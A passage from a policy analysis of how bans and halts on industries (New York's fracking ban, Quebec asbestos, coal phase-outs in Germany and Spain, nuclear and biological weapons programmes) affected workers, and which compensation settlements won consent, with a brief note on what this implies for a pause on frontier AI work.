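Fracking, or hydraulic fracturing, means pumping water, sand and chemicals into rock at high pressure to release oil or gas. The Marcellus Shale, one of the world's largest gas deposits, lies under New York and Pennsylvania. Companies began drilling it heavily in Pennsylvania around 2008. In 2008 New York's governor ordered an environmental review, and the state withheld permits for large-scale fracking during the review.

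The review took more than six years. In 2011 the state's consultants estimated that drilling would support between 13,491 and 90,510 direct and indirect jobs at its peak, depending on how many wells companies drilled. Their middle estimate was 53,969, including 24,795 direct jobs. Construction unions wanted the work, and many landowners in the Southern Tier, a struggling region along the Pennsylvania border, hoped to lease their land to gas companies.

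New York Governor Andrew Cuomo's administration announced a fracking ban in December 2014, six weeks after he won re-election. The administration relied mainly on a health review that found too much uncertainty about the risks. Officials also said fracking's economic benefits would be much smaller than forecast, because local bans and other restrictions had put nearly two-thirds of the shale off limits. A Quinnipiac poll that month found 55% of voters in favour of the ban and 25% against. Some Southern Tier officials were angry enough to look into joining Pennsylvania, but the legislature wrote the ban into law in 2020.

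By then Pennsylvania was the country's second-largest gas producer, after Texas. The state Democratic committee had called for a moratorium in 2013, but Tom Wolf, the party's winning candidate for governor in 2014, proposed taxing the industry instead. In late 2019 the US Chamber of Commerce forecast that a national ban on fracking would cost Pennsylvania 609,000 jobs by 2025, about a tenth of all jobs in the state. The industry's own association, the Marcellus Shale Coalition, later published a study that attributed about 123,000 jobs to gas in 2022.

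| Jobs in Pennsylvania | Source | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| 609,000 | US Chamber of Commerce forecast | Losses across the whole economy after a national ban |
| About 123,000 | Marcellus Shale Coalition study | Direct, indirect and induced jobs |
| Roughly 17,000 to 26,000 | Government payroll data | Direct jobs, depending on the year and on which related industries are included |

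Direct jobs therefore made up less than 0.5% of the state's employment. The coalition's total implies roughly five to seven jobs for every direct one, far above the long-run figure of 1.9 that Bartik and Sotherland measured for a state. The Chamber's forecast is so much larger because it assumed that a ban would more than quadruple the price of natural gas and that households and factories everywhere would cut back. A national ban would have raised prices, and a count of gas workers leaves out that effect. But most of the 609,000 people in the forecast had no connection with drilling, so politicians who described them as fracking jobs were misleading voters.

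Fracking became an issue in the 2020 presidential election because Pennsylvania was closely divided. Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren promised a national ban while running for the Democratic nomination. Joe Biden, who won the nomination, proposed only to stop new permits on federal land, where little of Pennsylvania's drilling takes place. Donald Trump nevertheless told voters that Biden would end fracking and destroy the state's economy. Biden carried Pennsylvania by about 80,000 votes.

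Kamala Harris supported a fracking ban when she sought the 2020 Democratic nomination, and Trump's campaign replayed her remark throughout the 2024 race. Harris said that she would not ban fracking and that her values had not changed, and she lost Pennsylvania by about 120,000 votes. The state's 2020 and 2024 results don't show how many votes fracking moved, because voters cared more about other issues, above all the pandemic in 2020 and prices in 2024. In August 2020, a CBS News poll found that 52% of Pennsylvania voters opposed fracking. Harris's change of position is better evidence that leading Democrats thought a ban would lose them the state.

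If only one worker in several hundred had a direct job in gas, those jobs alone are unlikely to explain Democrats' fear of opposing fracking. Pipelines and gas-fired power stations had also given a lot of work to the building trades, whose members and leaders were important to Democrats in western Pennsylvania. Landowners received royalties, and a fee on wells had raised more than $2 billion for state and local governments since 2012. Fracking had many opponents, but many of them lived in or around Philadelphia, far from the wells, and would have voted Democratic anyway.

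In 2021, the Delaware River Basin Commission, made up of the governors of four states and a federal representative, banned fracking throughout the river's basin. The ban covered part of northeastern Pennsylvania that lies over the Marcellus Shale, where the commission had kept drillers out since 2010. Governor Wolf supported the ban, although he had refused to ban fracking in the rest of the state. No local gas workforce stood to lose its jobs in the basin. But the basin also provides drinking water for more than 13 million people, which may have been reason enough to support the ban.

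### Quebec's defence of asbestos

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire. Breathing its dust causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer that usually starts in the lining of the lungs. Companies began mining it in Quebec in the 1870s, around the towns of Thetford Mines and Asbestos. In the 1970s the province produced more than a million tonnes a year and the mines employed thousands of people.

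Quebec's miners' unions defended asbestos when other countries began to restrict it, although the dust endangered their own members. About 5,000 miners had struck in 1949 for protection from dust as well as higher pay, and dust was again a central issue in a long strike at Thetford Mines in 1975. In 1984 the unions joined the companies and the Canadian and Quebec governments in founding the Asbestos Institute, which promoted the "safe use" of chrysotile, the type of asbestos mined in Quebec. Clément Godbout, a former president of Quebec's largest union federation, later chaired the institute.

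The unions argued that modern mines were much less dusty and that buyers could handle the fibre safely. Safe handling was doubtful in the countries that bought most of the later output, such as India, where builders often cut asbestos cement without protection. The Canadian government also defended the industry abroad. It unsuccessfully challenged France's ban at the World Trade Organization and repeatedly helped keep chrysotile off an international list of hazardous substances whose importers must give informed consent.

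Rich countries stopped buying asbestos anyway, and by 2010 Canada produced only about a tenth as much as in the 1970s. The last two mines, which together employed a few hundred workers, stopped production in 2011. The owners of one, the Jeffrey mine in the town of Asbestos, wanted to reopen it as an underground mine but could not raise enough money privately.

In June 2012 Quebec's Liberal government offered the mine a loan of C$58 million. Supporters expected the mine to provide 400 to 500 direct jobs for at least 20 years in a town of about 7,000 people. The mayor and the miners welcomed the loan, while doctors' organisations and public-health experts condemned it. Pauline Marois, leader of the opposition Parti Québécois, promised during that summer's election campaign to cancel the loan and spend the money on diversifying the local economy.

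Marois won in September and cancelled the loan. Ten days after the election, the federal government announced that it would stop opposing the international listing and provide up to C$50 million for the asbestos region. Christian Paradis, the minister who made the announcement, represented Thetford Mines in Parliament and had long defended the asbestos industry. He blamed Marois for the decision to end the industry. Canada banned asbestos in 2018, with the support of the Canadian Labour Congress, the main national union federation. In 2020, the town of Asbestos changed its name to Val-des-Sources.

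Jobs had a clearer influence here than in California's nuclear vote. Both levels of government defended a dangerous product for decades after its market began to shrink, and the loan was explicitly meant to save a mining town. The town lost this protection when a party that did not depend on its votes came to power. The districts around both mines had elected Liberals. By then there were no working miners to lay off. The workers and the town had little say in the settlement. They had asked for a mine, but the two governments decided not to support one and offered money for other businesses instead.

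### Why some halts lasted

Halts were easier to win where nobody yet held the jobs at stake. California's moratorium on new reactors and the fracking bans in New York and the Delaware basin all lasted, while Proposition 15 and the proposals to stop drilling in Pennsylvania failed. As with weapons, people who had jobs to lose had more influence than people who might be hired later. But an early halt is also easier because companies have invested less, governments don't yet rely on the tax revenue, and customers aren't yet using the product.

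Demand seems to have mattered at least as much. PG&E agreed to close Diablo Canyon when it expected to need less of the plant's electricity, and the state kept it open when power became scarce. Quebec gave up on asbestos after most buyers had stopped using it. In Pennsylvania, gas production was still growing, so a ban would have ended a profitable business. Falling demand was not essential to a ban, though, because New York prohibited drilling that companies had been eager to start, at least before gas prices fell.

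The workers at Diablo Canyon helped write their settlement and received better terms than the Quebec miners, but theirs was the closure that the state reversed. Including the union removed an important opponent and made a planned closure possible, but it could not make the union want the closure once there was an alternative. Environmental groups that hoped for a permanent commitment would also have needed something like replacement power ready on time or new jobs that the union had reason to defend.

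These cases are too few to prove a rule, and they are well-known disputes. A list of every proposed halt would include many that failed unnoticed or succeeded without a fight. The decision-makers also differed, from Californian voters to a governor who had just won re-election. Existing jobs and strong demand often occur together, as they did in Pennsylvania, so it is hard to say which protected the industry. The 2010 drilling moratorium in the Gulf of Mexico is a partial exception to the pattern because it stopped work that thousands of people were already doing, but it was meant to last only six months.

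## What happens to workers and places after a halt

Most people who lose their jobs in a plant closure find other work, but it usually pays less, and the gap can last for decades. Economists know this from tax and payroll records, which let them follow workers from one employer to the next. Most of the closures in these records came from recessions or competition, and few came from bans. They are still a useful guide to a ban's effects, because a laid-off machinist faces much the same job market whatever closed the plant.

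### What a lost job costs

In the early 1980s, steelworks and other large employers in Pennsylvania laid off thousands of people. *Long-term earnings losses of high-seniority displaced workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) tracked the quarterly pay of 5% of the state's workers from 1974 to 1986. It compared workers who kept the same employer throughout with about 6,400 who had spent at least six years with one employer and then left after it had shrunk by 30% or more. Most people who left such firms had probably lost their jobs rather than quit.

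Workers who left their jobs at the end of 1981 had earned an average of $21,868 a year in the late 1970s, in 1987 dollars. In 1986 they earned $19,759, about $2,100 less. Over the same years, the pay of workers who kept their jobs rose by about $3,100. Losing their jobs therefore cost those who left about $5,200 a year, and comparing only their old and new pay would miss more than half of that loss.

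Across the whole sample, displaced workers earned 40% less than expected in the first year and about 25% less in the fifth. Their pay hardly recovered after the third year. If the gap lasted until retirement, each worker would lose about $80,000 in present value, or more than three years' pay. Nearly all found steady work within 18 months, so at most a quarter of the loss came from unemployment and the rest came from lower pay in later jobs.

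Earnings losses depended a good deal on the type of work. After five years, former steel and other metal workers were earning 40% less than expected, but people from finance, insurance and real estate were earning only 3.5% less. Factory workers who found another factory job lost less than 20%, while those who left manufacturing lost 38%. This gives some support to economic conversion, which would keep machinists in factories. But even those who returned to the same industry lost about 17%, perhaps because their seniority and knowledge of their old firm were of little use to a new employer.

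Jacobson and his co-authors estimated that workers with this much seniority made up only about 18% of displaced workers nationwide, so these figures do not describe a typical layoff. But the study also left out the roughly one in four such workers who never again appeared in the state's pay records. Some had moved away or become self-employed, but others were probably out of work. Counting them all as earning nothing would have raised the estimated losses by about 15 percentage points.

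Davis and von Wachter (2011), in *Recessions and the Costs of Job Loss*, used national Social Security records to study men aged 50 or younger who had at least three years with their employer. Men who lost their jobs in a mass layoff during an expansion earned 25% less than expected in the first year and about 10% less after ten years. For men laid off in a recession, the loss was 39% in the first year and 15 to 20% after ten years. The same cancellation can therefore do much more harm in a slump, such as the one the supersonic transport's workers faced in 1971. Davis and von Wachter also note that American employers lay off millions of people every quarter, and that many, perhaps most, of these layoffs cause little hardship.

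Some of the harm is to health. In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), Sullivan and von Wachter matched the Pennsylvania records to death records and found that death rates among long-serving men rose by up to 100% soon after they lost their jobs. The rates stayed above those of comparable men for 20 years, which implies a loss of 1 to 1.5 years of life. Davis and von Wachter call this a very bad case because Pennsylvania's recession was so deep. But researchers have also found higher death rates after job loss in Sweden and Norway, where everyone has public health insurance. Other studies have found that the children of laid-off workers do worse at school. Compensation might prevent the harm caused by lost income, but perhaps not the harm caused by stress.

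### How small net losses can hide large personal ones

In 1990 Congress strengthened the Clean Air Act, and many counties were in breach of a federal pollution limit for the first time. Polluting plants there had to cut their emissions, often by installing expensive equipment. Walker (2013), in *The Transitional Costs of Sectoral Reallocation*, used census records to follow the people who worked in those plants before the change. Walker compared them with workers in cleaner industries in the same counties and with workers in polluting industries elsewhere.

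The average worker in a newly regulated plant lost about 20% of one year's pay in total, according to IZA's *Award-winning paper on the costs of environmental policy* (2016). Walker put these workers' combined loss at $5.4 billion. In the 2012 working paper, workers who stayed with their employer lost almost nothing, while those who left within four years lost more than 130% of a year's pay.

Employment in the regulated industries fell by about 15% in five years, but the lost jobs were only 0.7% of all jobs in the affected counties. A county with 100,000 jobs would have lost 700. If employment there was otherwise growing by 1% a year, other employers would have added that many jobs in less than nine months. The official total would then show no lasting loss, though 700 people might each have lost more than a year's pay. The total also leaves out pay cuts, so a machinist who became a security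 guard at two-thirds of the old wage would count the same as before.

A campaigner who says a regulation barely affected employment and a union that says it badly hurt its members can therefore both be right. The workers' losses also don't measure the country's overall loss, because other people gained. Even in the working paper, which put the workers' losses higher, at $9 billion, most estimates of the health benefits were about 100 times as large. But the people who breathed cleaner air did not compensate the workers, and the government's programmes for displaced workers covered only a small part of the loss.

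The Clean Air Act rules were closer to a slowdown than a ban, because the plants could keep operating. Many of the workers also lived in large urban labour markets, and Walker suggests this is one reason their pay recovered faster than that of the Pennsylvania workers.

### Coal workers had fewer places to go

American coal mining lost more than half its jobs between 2011 and 2021, mainly because natural gas became cheaper. Colmer, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Transitional Costs and the Decline of Coal*, followed about 29,500 people who had worked full-time in coal for the five years before the decline. Between 2012 and 2019, these workers lost 1.6 years of pay compared with similar workers outside the industry, or nearly $150,000 each at their 2011 average pay of $92,000. The figure includes those who kept their coal jobs.

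The miners worked about a third of a year less than the comparison group over the period, and earned 17% less per year when they worked. Those who left coal earned 30% less per year of employment. Moving to another region or industry helped little, and more of the miners' income came from federal disability payments. Only 7% of the miners had a college degree, against 38% of the comparison group. As Hanson (2022) notes, coal, oil and gas have paid relatively high wages to people without college degrees, so few other jobs open to a miner pay as well.

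FREE Policy Briefs' *The Cost of Climate Change Policy* (2022) reports that British miners who lost their jobs in the pit closures under Margaret Thatcher saw their earnings fall by 80 to 90% in the first year, compared with those of similar factory workers. Miners who found other work earned 40% less per hour or week than before, and the losses were still significant after 15 years.

Germany's coal phase-out is closer to the halts that campaigners propose, because the government ordered it and set a schedule that lets some plants run until 2038. Triantafyllou (2026), in *Earnings lost in the green transition*, found that the phase-out law reduced affected workers' annual earnings by 8.6% and their days in work by 5.4%. Nearly all of the loss fell on people in electricity generation rather than mining. These losses are much smaller than those of the British miners, though more German plants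 have yet to close.

A slower schedule does not help everyone. *The Labor Market Consequences of Rapid Sectoral Shifts* (Grigsby and Zorzi, 2026) models the climate transition and finds that finishing in 2050 instead of 2060 would reduce the average worker's loss but make the worst losses a fifth larger. In the model, one industry grows as the other shrinks. Banning a weapon or a mine does not by itself create a growing industry, so a faster ban may not reduce the average loss.

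### What happened around closed military bases

Most counties that lost military bases between 1971 and 1994 lost no more jobs than the bases themselves had provided, according to Hooker and Knetter's *Measuring the Economic Effects of Military Base Closures* (2001). Local officials usually expect a closure to ruin the area, but income per person hardly changed on average. The estimated job multipliers were mostly below one, much lower than those in the usual forecasts.

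Part of the explanation is that when a base closes, the armed forces transfer most of the uniformed staff, who keep their pay, take their families with them and do not compete with their former neighbours for work. When a missile plant closes, its machinists are still in town and looking for jobs. Income per person can also hold steady while a town shrinks, because the people who leave take their incomes with them.

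The average also hides differences between places. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Base Closures* (2011) warns that a closure may do more harm where the economy has long been declining than where it is growing and varied. The government ordered 97 major closures between 1988 and 1995, but *The effect of military base closures on rural county economies* found only eight counties outside metropolitan areas that lost 1,500 or more jobs, so an average over all closures is a poor guide to what happens in such places.

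New employers on closed military bases replaced many of the lost jobs, but slowly. Federal auditors reported in 2005 that closures since 1988 had eliminated about 130,000 civilian jobs on the bases, and that businesses and public agencies on the same land had created about 72% as many. Some of those employers may have moved from elsewhere in the county, which would make the net gain smaller. The auditors also found that 43 of 62 affected communities had unemployment at or below the national rate in 2004. Some of the other 19 may have had high unemployment before their bases closed.

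### Towns that depend on one industry

A closed coal mine leaves less for new employers to reuse than a closed air base, which can become an airport. The nearest large employer is often another mine that is also in trouble. *Trapped or Transferred* (2026) describes two difficulties that tend to occur together in such places. Workers have specialised skills, and a few companies control most of the jobs, which lets them hold down pay. A laid-off miner may therefore have to choose between a poor local offer and moving away.

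Moving can be expensive because houses lose value when the mines lose business. Kraynak (2025), in *The Local Economic and Welfare Consequences of Demand Shocks for Coal Country*, estimated the effects on American mining regions as power stations bought less coal. Most of the lost jobs were in mining and closely related industries, so the damage to other local employers was limited. But fewer people moved in, home values fell, and local governments spent less on education. Kraynak put the total cost to residents at about $0.85 billion. Some of it fell on homeowners and schoolchildren whose families had never worked in coal, and who would get nothing from a scheme that paid only the miners.

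Few people in coal country retrained. Coal employment in Appalachia fell by more than half in five years, and Krause found in *Adjusting to the Energy Transition* that government payments per person rose significantly in the areas that depended most on mining. These payments replaced some of the lost income, but Krause found no detectable change in education after high school.

Workers who lose their jobs fare much better in a city with a diverse economy. In the Pennsylvania study, workers who lost their jobs in Pittsburgh in 1982 were still earning 34% less than expected after five years, compared with 19% less for those in Philadelphia in 1985. Pittsburgh was a large city, but it depended heavily on steel and was in a severe recession at the time, and having other employers nearby helps much less if they are all laying people off too.

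### A rough bill for full compensation

Davis and von Wachter's figures can be used to estimate the cost of fully compensating workers. They added up each man's lost earnings over 20 years, giving later years less weight, and divided the total by his previous annual pay. The table applies their results to the hypothetical missile plant described earlier, which employed 1,000 people at $60,000 a year.

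| Unemployment rate when the plant closes | Loss in years of pay | Loss per worker | Bill for 1,000 workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 1.06 | $63,600 | $63.6 million |
| 7 to 7.9% | 2.07 | $124,200 | $124.2 million |
| 8% or more | 2.82 | $169,200 | $169.2 million |
| Average, 1980–2005 | 1.71 | $102,600 | $102.6 million |

The average bill is about half of the plant's $200 million in annual sales, so a government that cancelled the missile could pay it with about six months of savings. Including the 600 supplier workers would raise the bill to about $164 million. If falling orders would have ended 400 of the plant's 1,000 jobs within three years anyway, the bill for the plant's other 600 workers would be about $62 million.

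These sums are rough. They assume every worker is a man aged 50 or younger with at least three years in the job, and newer employees usually lose less. Women lost 1.5 years of pay on average, compared with 1.7 for men. The sums also leave out tax, unemployment benefits, damage to health and the town's losses.

The same method gives a much higher cost for the nuclear freeze. Glennon thought that a freeze in 1983 might put 300,000 jobs at risk, and unemployment that year averaged more than 9%. If those workers earned $20,000 a year, full compensation would have cost about $17 billion, around a sixth of the $100 billion that Forsberg expected a freeze to save over the decade. The savings could have covered the workers' losses if Congress had set the money aside.

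### How much of this applies to a pause

None of these estimates applies to a worker whose employer calls them back after a few months. Davis and von Wachter deliberately excluded firms that shrank and soon recovered. Much of the long-term loss seems to come from starting again with a new employer, whereas a worker who returns to their old job keeps the seniority and knowledge of the firm that had raised their pay. Walker's finding that people who stayed with their employers lost almost nothing is probably a better guide to a short pause, if companies keep their staff as many drilling companies did in 2010.

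But few temporary layoffs last more than a year, as Davis and von Wachter note. During a longer pause, many people would have to take other jobs, and some employers would not reopen. The figures for permanent job loss would then apply to a growing share of the workforce. Workers also lose pay while they wait. In Pennsylvania, earnings began to fall about three years before people finally lost their jobs, and temporary layoffs could explain about half of that early drop in earnings.

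A pause could in some ways be harder on a town than a closure. Places that lost bases recovered partly because new employers took over the land and buildings. A company that expects to resume work has reason to keep its site empty and ask its workers not to settle elsewhere. House prices might hold up better if buyers believed in the restart date, but the studies of bases and coal counties cannot show this, because those closures and job losses were not meant to be temporary.

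The studies of miners and steelworkers are a poor guide to how a pause would affect frontier AI researchers, who are highly educated and mostly live in large cities with many other technology companies. The Pennsylvania finance workers are a closer match. Their earnings loss was only 3.5% when measured against workers in all industries, but about 25% when measured against colleagues who had kept their jobs in finance, where pay was rising fast. AI researchers who had to leave the field could likewise keep earning far more than most people and still lose a large part of what they would have made.

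## Compensation, phased change and other settlements

A government that halts an activity can try to make up for the losses by paying the displaced workers, investing in their region or finding them new work. It can also change the legislature's voting procedure so that a few members protecting local jobs can't block a halt that most others accept.

| Settlement | What workers or places get | Who pays | What triggers it |
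|---|---|---|---|
| Superfund for workers (proposed, 1990s) | Full pay, benefits and college tuition | Federal government | Job loss caused by an environmental rule or accident |
| US nuclear workers' law, 1992 | Severance, retraining, first claim on cleanup jobs | Energy Department | A planned cut in staff at a nuclear weapons site |
| US trade adjustment assistance, 1962–2022 | Longer unemployment pay, retraining | Federal government | An official finding that imports cost the jobs |
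| German coal exit, 2020 | Early-retirement pay, investment in coal regions | Federal government, mainly | A law setting closing dates up to 2038 |
| Spanish mining agreement, 2018 | Early retirement, redundancy pay, local investment | Spanish government | A deal signed before the mines closed |
| Fort Detrick, 1971 | Cancer research at a former weapons laboratory | Federal government | The end of the biological weapons programme |
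| Nuclear weapons laboratories, 1990s | New research on existing weapons | Energy Department | The end of nuclear tests |
| US base-closure commission, 1988–2005 | Planning grants and surplus land for towns | Federal government | A list that Congress fails to reject |

### Payments to workers

Tony Mazzocchi, a leader of the Oil, Chemical and Atomic Workers (OCAW), opposed nuclear weapons although some of the union's members made them. The history website Bunk traces his answer to this problem to the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s. Les Leopold, who worked with Mazzocchi, writes in Common Dreams that Mazzocchi wanted the government to give every worker who lost a job a living allowance and college tuition, as the GI Bill had done for American veterans after the Second World War. According to Leopold, Mazzocchi wanted no time limit on this support but accepted a limit of four years when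 colleagues objected to the cost.

Mazzocchi called the idea a "superfund for workers", after the Superfund programme for cleaning up toxic waste. OCAW's *Understanding the Conflict Between Jobs and the Environment* (1993) explains the comparison with a case from Marshall, Illinois. In 1987 federal regulators made a company stop selling two pesticides in the United States, and the company soon closed its plant there. The government ordered more than $10 million of work on the contaminated soil, while many of the workers could not find comparable jobs. Under federal law, the government had also compensated pesticide makers for banned products. In one case it paid $45 million for lost sales and $145 million for storage, but the workers received nothing.

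OCAW proposed that anyone who lost a job to an environmental rule or accident receive tuition, plus full wages and benefits until a comparable job became available. The union estimated the cost at $40,000 a year per person, or $40 billion a year for a million people. It listed some offsetting savings but no tax to raise the money. It also cited official figures showing that environmental rules had eliminated fewer than 2,000 jobs by the early 1980s. Supporting 2,000 people for four years would have cost only $320 million, so the total cost depended almost entirely on who qualified. Narrow eligibility would have kept the program cheap, but officials would have had to determine why each plant closed, and workers laid off for any other reason would have received nothing.

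OCAW also criticised environmentalists who answered fears about jobs with studies showing that regulation created more work than it destroyed. Leopold says he renamed the idea "just transition" in a talk in 1995, while Bunk credits Mazzocchi with the phrase. Many governments and unions have since adopted it, usually without the promise of full pay.

Congress never created the superfund, but it passed a narrower law for nuclear weapons workers. The union OCAW warned in *DOE Nuclear Communities Across America to Suffer Massive Job Loss* (1992) that up to 30,000 people could lose their jobs as weapons production ended. It wanted the companies cleaning up the contaminated sites to retrain and hire the existing workers first. More than 20 national unions supported the bill, along with Friends of the Earth and peace groups near the plants. The nuclear freeze campaign had rarely managed such an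 alliance with weapons workers. The Energy Department and the Laborers' union opposed the bill. The Laborers had agreements with companies bidding for the cleanup and wanted their own members to do the work.

Congress put a version of the bill into the defence law for 1993. When the Energy Department decides to change the workforce at a nuclear weapons site, it has to write a plan with unions and local officials. The plan should minimise layoffs, for example through early retirement, and give laid-off workers preference in rehiring. But the U.S. Code requires retraining for cleanup work only "to the extent practicable".

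The benefits were far smaller than Mazzocchi had wanted. The department's contractors cut about 46,000 of their 149,000 jobs between 1993 and 1999, according to *Department of Energy Workforce Reduction* (1999), a report by the federal auditor GAO. From 1994 to 1998 the department spent $853 million on workers, or about $18,500 for each job cut. In 1998 the average payment to someone laid off was $10,685, and the average help with education was $1,662. People who left voluntarily received an average of $5,523 at the Fernald uranium plant in Ohio and $64,907 at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. Such gaps were mostly due to differences in pay, length of service and local plans.

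The department also spent $179 million on communities, but it judged each project on its merits, not by how badly a place needed help. Rocky Flats, near Denver, got $24 million, while Richland, Washington, got $18 million despite having more than twice the unemployment rate and nearly twice the job losses. GAO found that five of the eight sites that received money would not have qualified for the government's main programme for distressed areas.

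Trade adjustment assistance gave far more Americans a claim to compensation, and for much longer. Congress created it in 1962, after unions had demanded it in return for supporting lower tariffs. Groups of workers could petition the government, which investigated whether they had lost their jobs because of imports. The original test was so strict that no group of workers passed it until 1969. Congress relaxed the test in 1974, and laid-off car workers were soon claiming in large numbers. President Reagan then cut the programme, as Gazmararian and Tingley (2022) recall in *Embedded Liberalism from the Ground Up*.

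In later years the programme mainly offered longer unemployment pay to people who entered training. Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could instead receive half the difference between their old and new pay, up to a limit. A 2012 evaluation for the Labor Department found that participants were still earning less than similar workers four years after losing their jobs, partly because training had delayed their return to work.

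The economist Benjamin Hyman later reached a more favourable result by comparing workers whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. Over ten years, the workers who got help earned about $50,000 more in total, although their yearly advantage had disappeared by the end. Hyman's comparison is more convincing because it depended largely on which investigator a worker happened to get, not on who chose to enrol. His result suggests that retraining can replace a useful part of a displaced worker's losses, but not all of them.

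Congress let the programme's authority to approve new groups of workers lapse in July 2022. Unions had accepted lower tariffs partly in exchange for this programme, which later governments could shrink or end.

### Germany's money for coal regions

In 2018 the German government appointed a commission to plan the end of coal power. Its members came from industry, unions, environmental groups, research institutes and the coal regions. In January 2019 all but one of the 28 voting members supported ending coal power by 2038, and parliament passed the main laws in 2020.

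The settlement paid almost everyone who could obstruct it. Owners of lignite (brown coal) mines and power stations were to receive about €4.35 billion. Coal workers aged 58 or over could stop work and draw "adjustment pay" for up to five years, until their pensions began. According to the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH, 2026), three lignite regions could receive up to €40 billion by 2038, and smaller coal areas a little over €1 billion.

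About 20,000 people worked in lignite when the commission reported, so the regional money is about €2 million per direct job. Most of it is for railways, research institutes, business sites and other public projects, not the workers themselves. The government had approved 3,575 applications for adjustment pay by the end of October 2026, according to the Bundestag's *Absicherung der Beschäftigten beim Kohleausstieg* (2026).

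The power stations are closing faster than the new projects are opening. pv magazine's *Bundesnetzagentur hält kein Kohleverfeuerungsverbot für erforderlich* (2026) reported that enough had left the market by 1 September 2026 to put Germany below its legal limit on coal capacity for 2029. The official evaluation, RWI's *Begleitende Evaluierung des Investitionsgesetzes Kohleregionen (InvKG) und des STARK-Bundesprogramms* (2025), found that projects were moving slowly and that by the end of 2024 the government had paid out only a small share of the money it had approved. Of 29 promised rail projects, only a station at Bitterfeld was complete in early 2026, according to dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Kaum Schienenausbau in Kohleregionen* (2026).

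Oliver Holtemöller, who coordinates the evaluation at the Halle institute, said in IWH (2025) that the money had produced no quick economic effects, and that nobody should have expected any. Railways take many years to plan and build, and most of the period to 2038 is still ahead. But a miner who was 50 when the laws passed will be 68 in 2038. Adjustment pay can support that miner until retirement, while a new railway is more likely to help people who are now at school.

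The final closing dates are not entirely secure either. The law required a review of the coal exit by 15 August 2026, but the economy ministry postponed it until companies had bid to build new gas-fired power stations, according to the same agency's *Ministerium verschiebt Bericht zum Kohleausstieg in NRW* (2026). The Rhineland is due to stop burning lignite in 2030, eight years before the national deadline. If too few gas plants are ready, Germany may have to choose, as California did at Diablo Canyon, between keeping to an agreed closure and securing the electricity supply.

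### Spain's agreement and what voters did

Spain's 2018 mining agreement was much smaller and quicker. The Socialist government that took office that June negotiated for six weeks with unions, mining companies and the mining regions. The agreement closed 28 coal mines by the end of 2019 and provided €250 million for the mining areas up to 2027. That was about €149,000 for each of the estimated 1,677 miners and subcontractors who stood to lose their jobs, though part of the money was for local businesses and restoring land.

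Miners over 48, or with 25 years' service, could retire early. Younger miners received €10,000, 35 days' pay for each year of service and access to retraining. A miner with 15 years' service would have received about 1.4 years' pay plus the €10,000, nearly as much as the 1.7 years' pay that displaced American men lose on average.

In *How to Get Coal Country to Vote for Climate Policy*, Bolet, Green and González-Eguino (2023) examined whether voters in Spain's mining areas punished the Socialists in the April 2019 general election. They compared 108 coal-mining municipalities with 416 others in the same three provinces, Asturias, León and Teruel, over five elections from 2008 to 2019. Aldy made the same kind of comparison for the drilling moratorium. The Socialist vote had moved in parallel in the two groups until 2016.

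In 2019 the party's share of the vote rose by 1.8 percentage points more in the mining municipalities than in the others, with a margin of error from about 0.5 to 3.1 points. The result was similar when Bolet and colleagues compared the mining areas with all of Spain, and the gain was larger closer to the mines. An earlier study found that governing parties lost 1.6 points in Spanish towns where an employer moved work abroad, so any gain was unexpected.

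Payments to individual miners do not seem to explain the gain, which was no bigger where miners made up more of the population. The gain was bigger in Asturias, where 31% of mining workers belonged to a union, compared with about 20% in León and Teruel. Union officials held local meetings to explain the agreement, and coal union representatives publicly endorsed the Socialists before the vote. This fits the idea that people trusted the deal because their unions did. But Asturias differs from the other two provinces in many other ways, and a comparison of three provinces can't separate the effect of unions from those differences. Bolet and her co-authors call this part of their evidence suggestive.

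Their main result is good evidence that a government need not lose votes over a closure, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The mines depended on subsidies, and European rules required uncompetitive mines that received state aid to close by the end of 2018. For many miners, the realistic alternative to the agreement was closure on worse terms. Workers in a growing industry would have much less reason to accept such an agreement. The Socialists also had close links with the unions, and there were few enough miners for the government to pay them generously. The election came only six months after the agreement, so voters were rewarding promises that the government had barely begun to keep.

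### New work for the same people

A third kind of settlement keeps people employed, often in the same buildings, but changes what they do. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. In October 1971 he visited its main research centre, the Fort Detrick army base in Frederick, Maryland, and announced that part of the base would become a national centre for cancer research. The centre opened the following year. The government also turned a biological weapons plant at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, into a laboratory for testing toxic substances.

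Fort Detrick suited cancer research because many scientists at the time suspected that viruses caused human cancers, and the base had sealed laboratories and staff who knew how to handle dangerous organisms. Congress was about to increase spending on cancer research, so the new centre had a guaranteed source of money, which the Lucas stewards never found for their products. The main failure was the delay of almost two years between the end of the weapons programme and the announcement of the cancer centre, by which time some scientists had left.

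Nixon ended the programme before offering its staff anything else, so the conversion did not secure the laboratory's consent. He could end it first partly because the defence secretary also thought biological weapons had little military value. The cancer centre did little to preserve the ability to make weapons. A separate army institute at Fort Detrick did more, because it kept studying anthrax and other diseases to develop vaccines and treatments. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons allows such defensive work, but the people who do it have to know how to grow the organisms. The FBI concluded that a scientist at the institute had sent the anthrax letters that killed five Americans in 2001. The scientist died before any trial, and an expert panel later said that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from.

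The settlement with the nuclear weapons laboratories came much closer to buying consent. The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in September 1992, just before a moratorium imposed by Congress. President Clinton then wanted a treaty permanently banning tests. Senators were unlikely to approve one unless the directors of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia laboratories said they could vouch for the country's weapons without exploding any.

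In 1995 Clinton supported a complete ban on nuclear testing but attached several conditions. The government would pay for a stockpile stewardship programme, in which scientists use computer simulations, lasers and small experiments to check ageing weapons. It would also maintain modern laboratories that could attract and keep good scientists, and preserve the basic ability to resume testing. The programme was to cost about $4.5 billion a year, and Livermore got a giant laser that eventually cost around $3.5 billion.

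Some disarmament campaigners called this a payoff to the laboratories. That is partly fair, although the weapons did need checking if the country was going to keep them. The money did not get Clinton everything he wanted. The laboratories had accepted the moratorium but were not enthusiastic about making it permanent. Their directors testified cautiously about the treaty in 1999, and the Senate rejected it 51 to 48.

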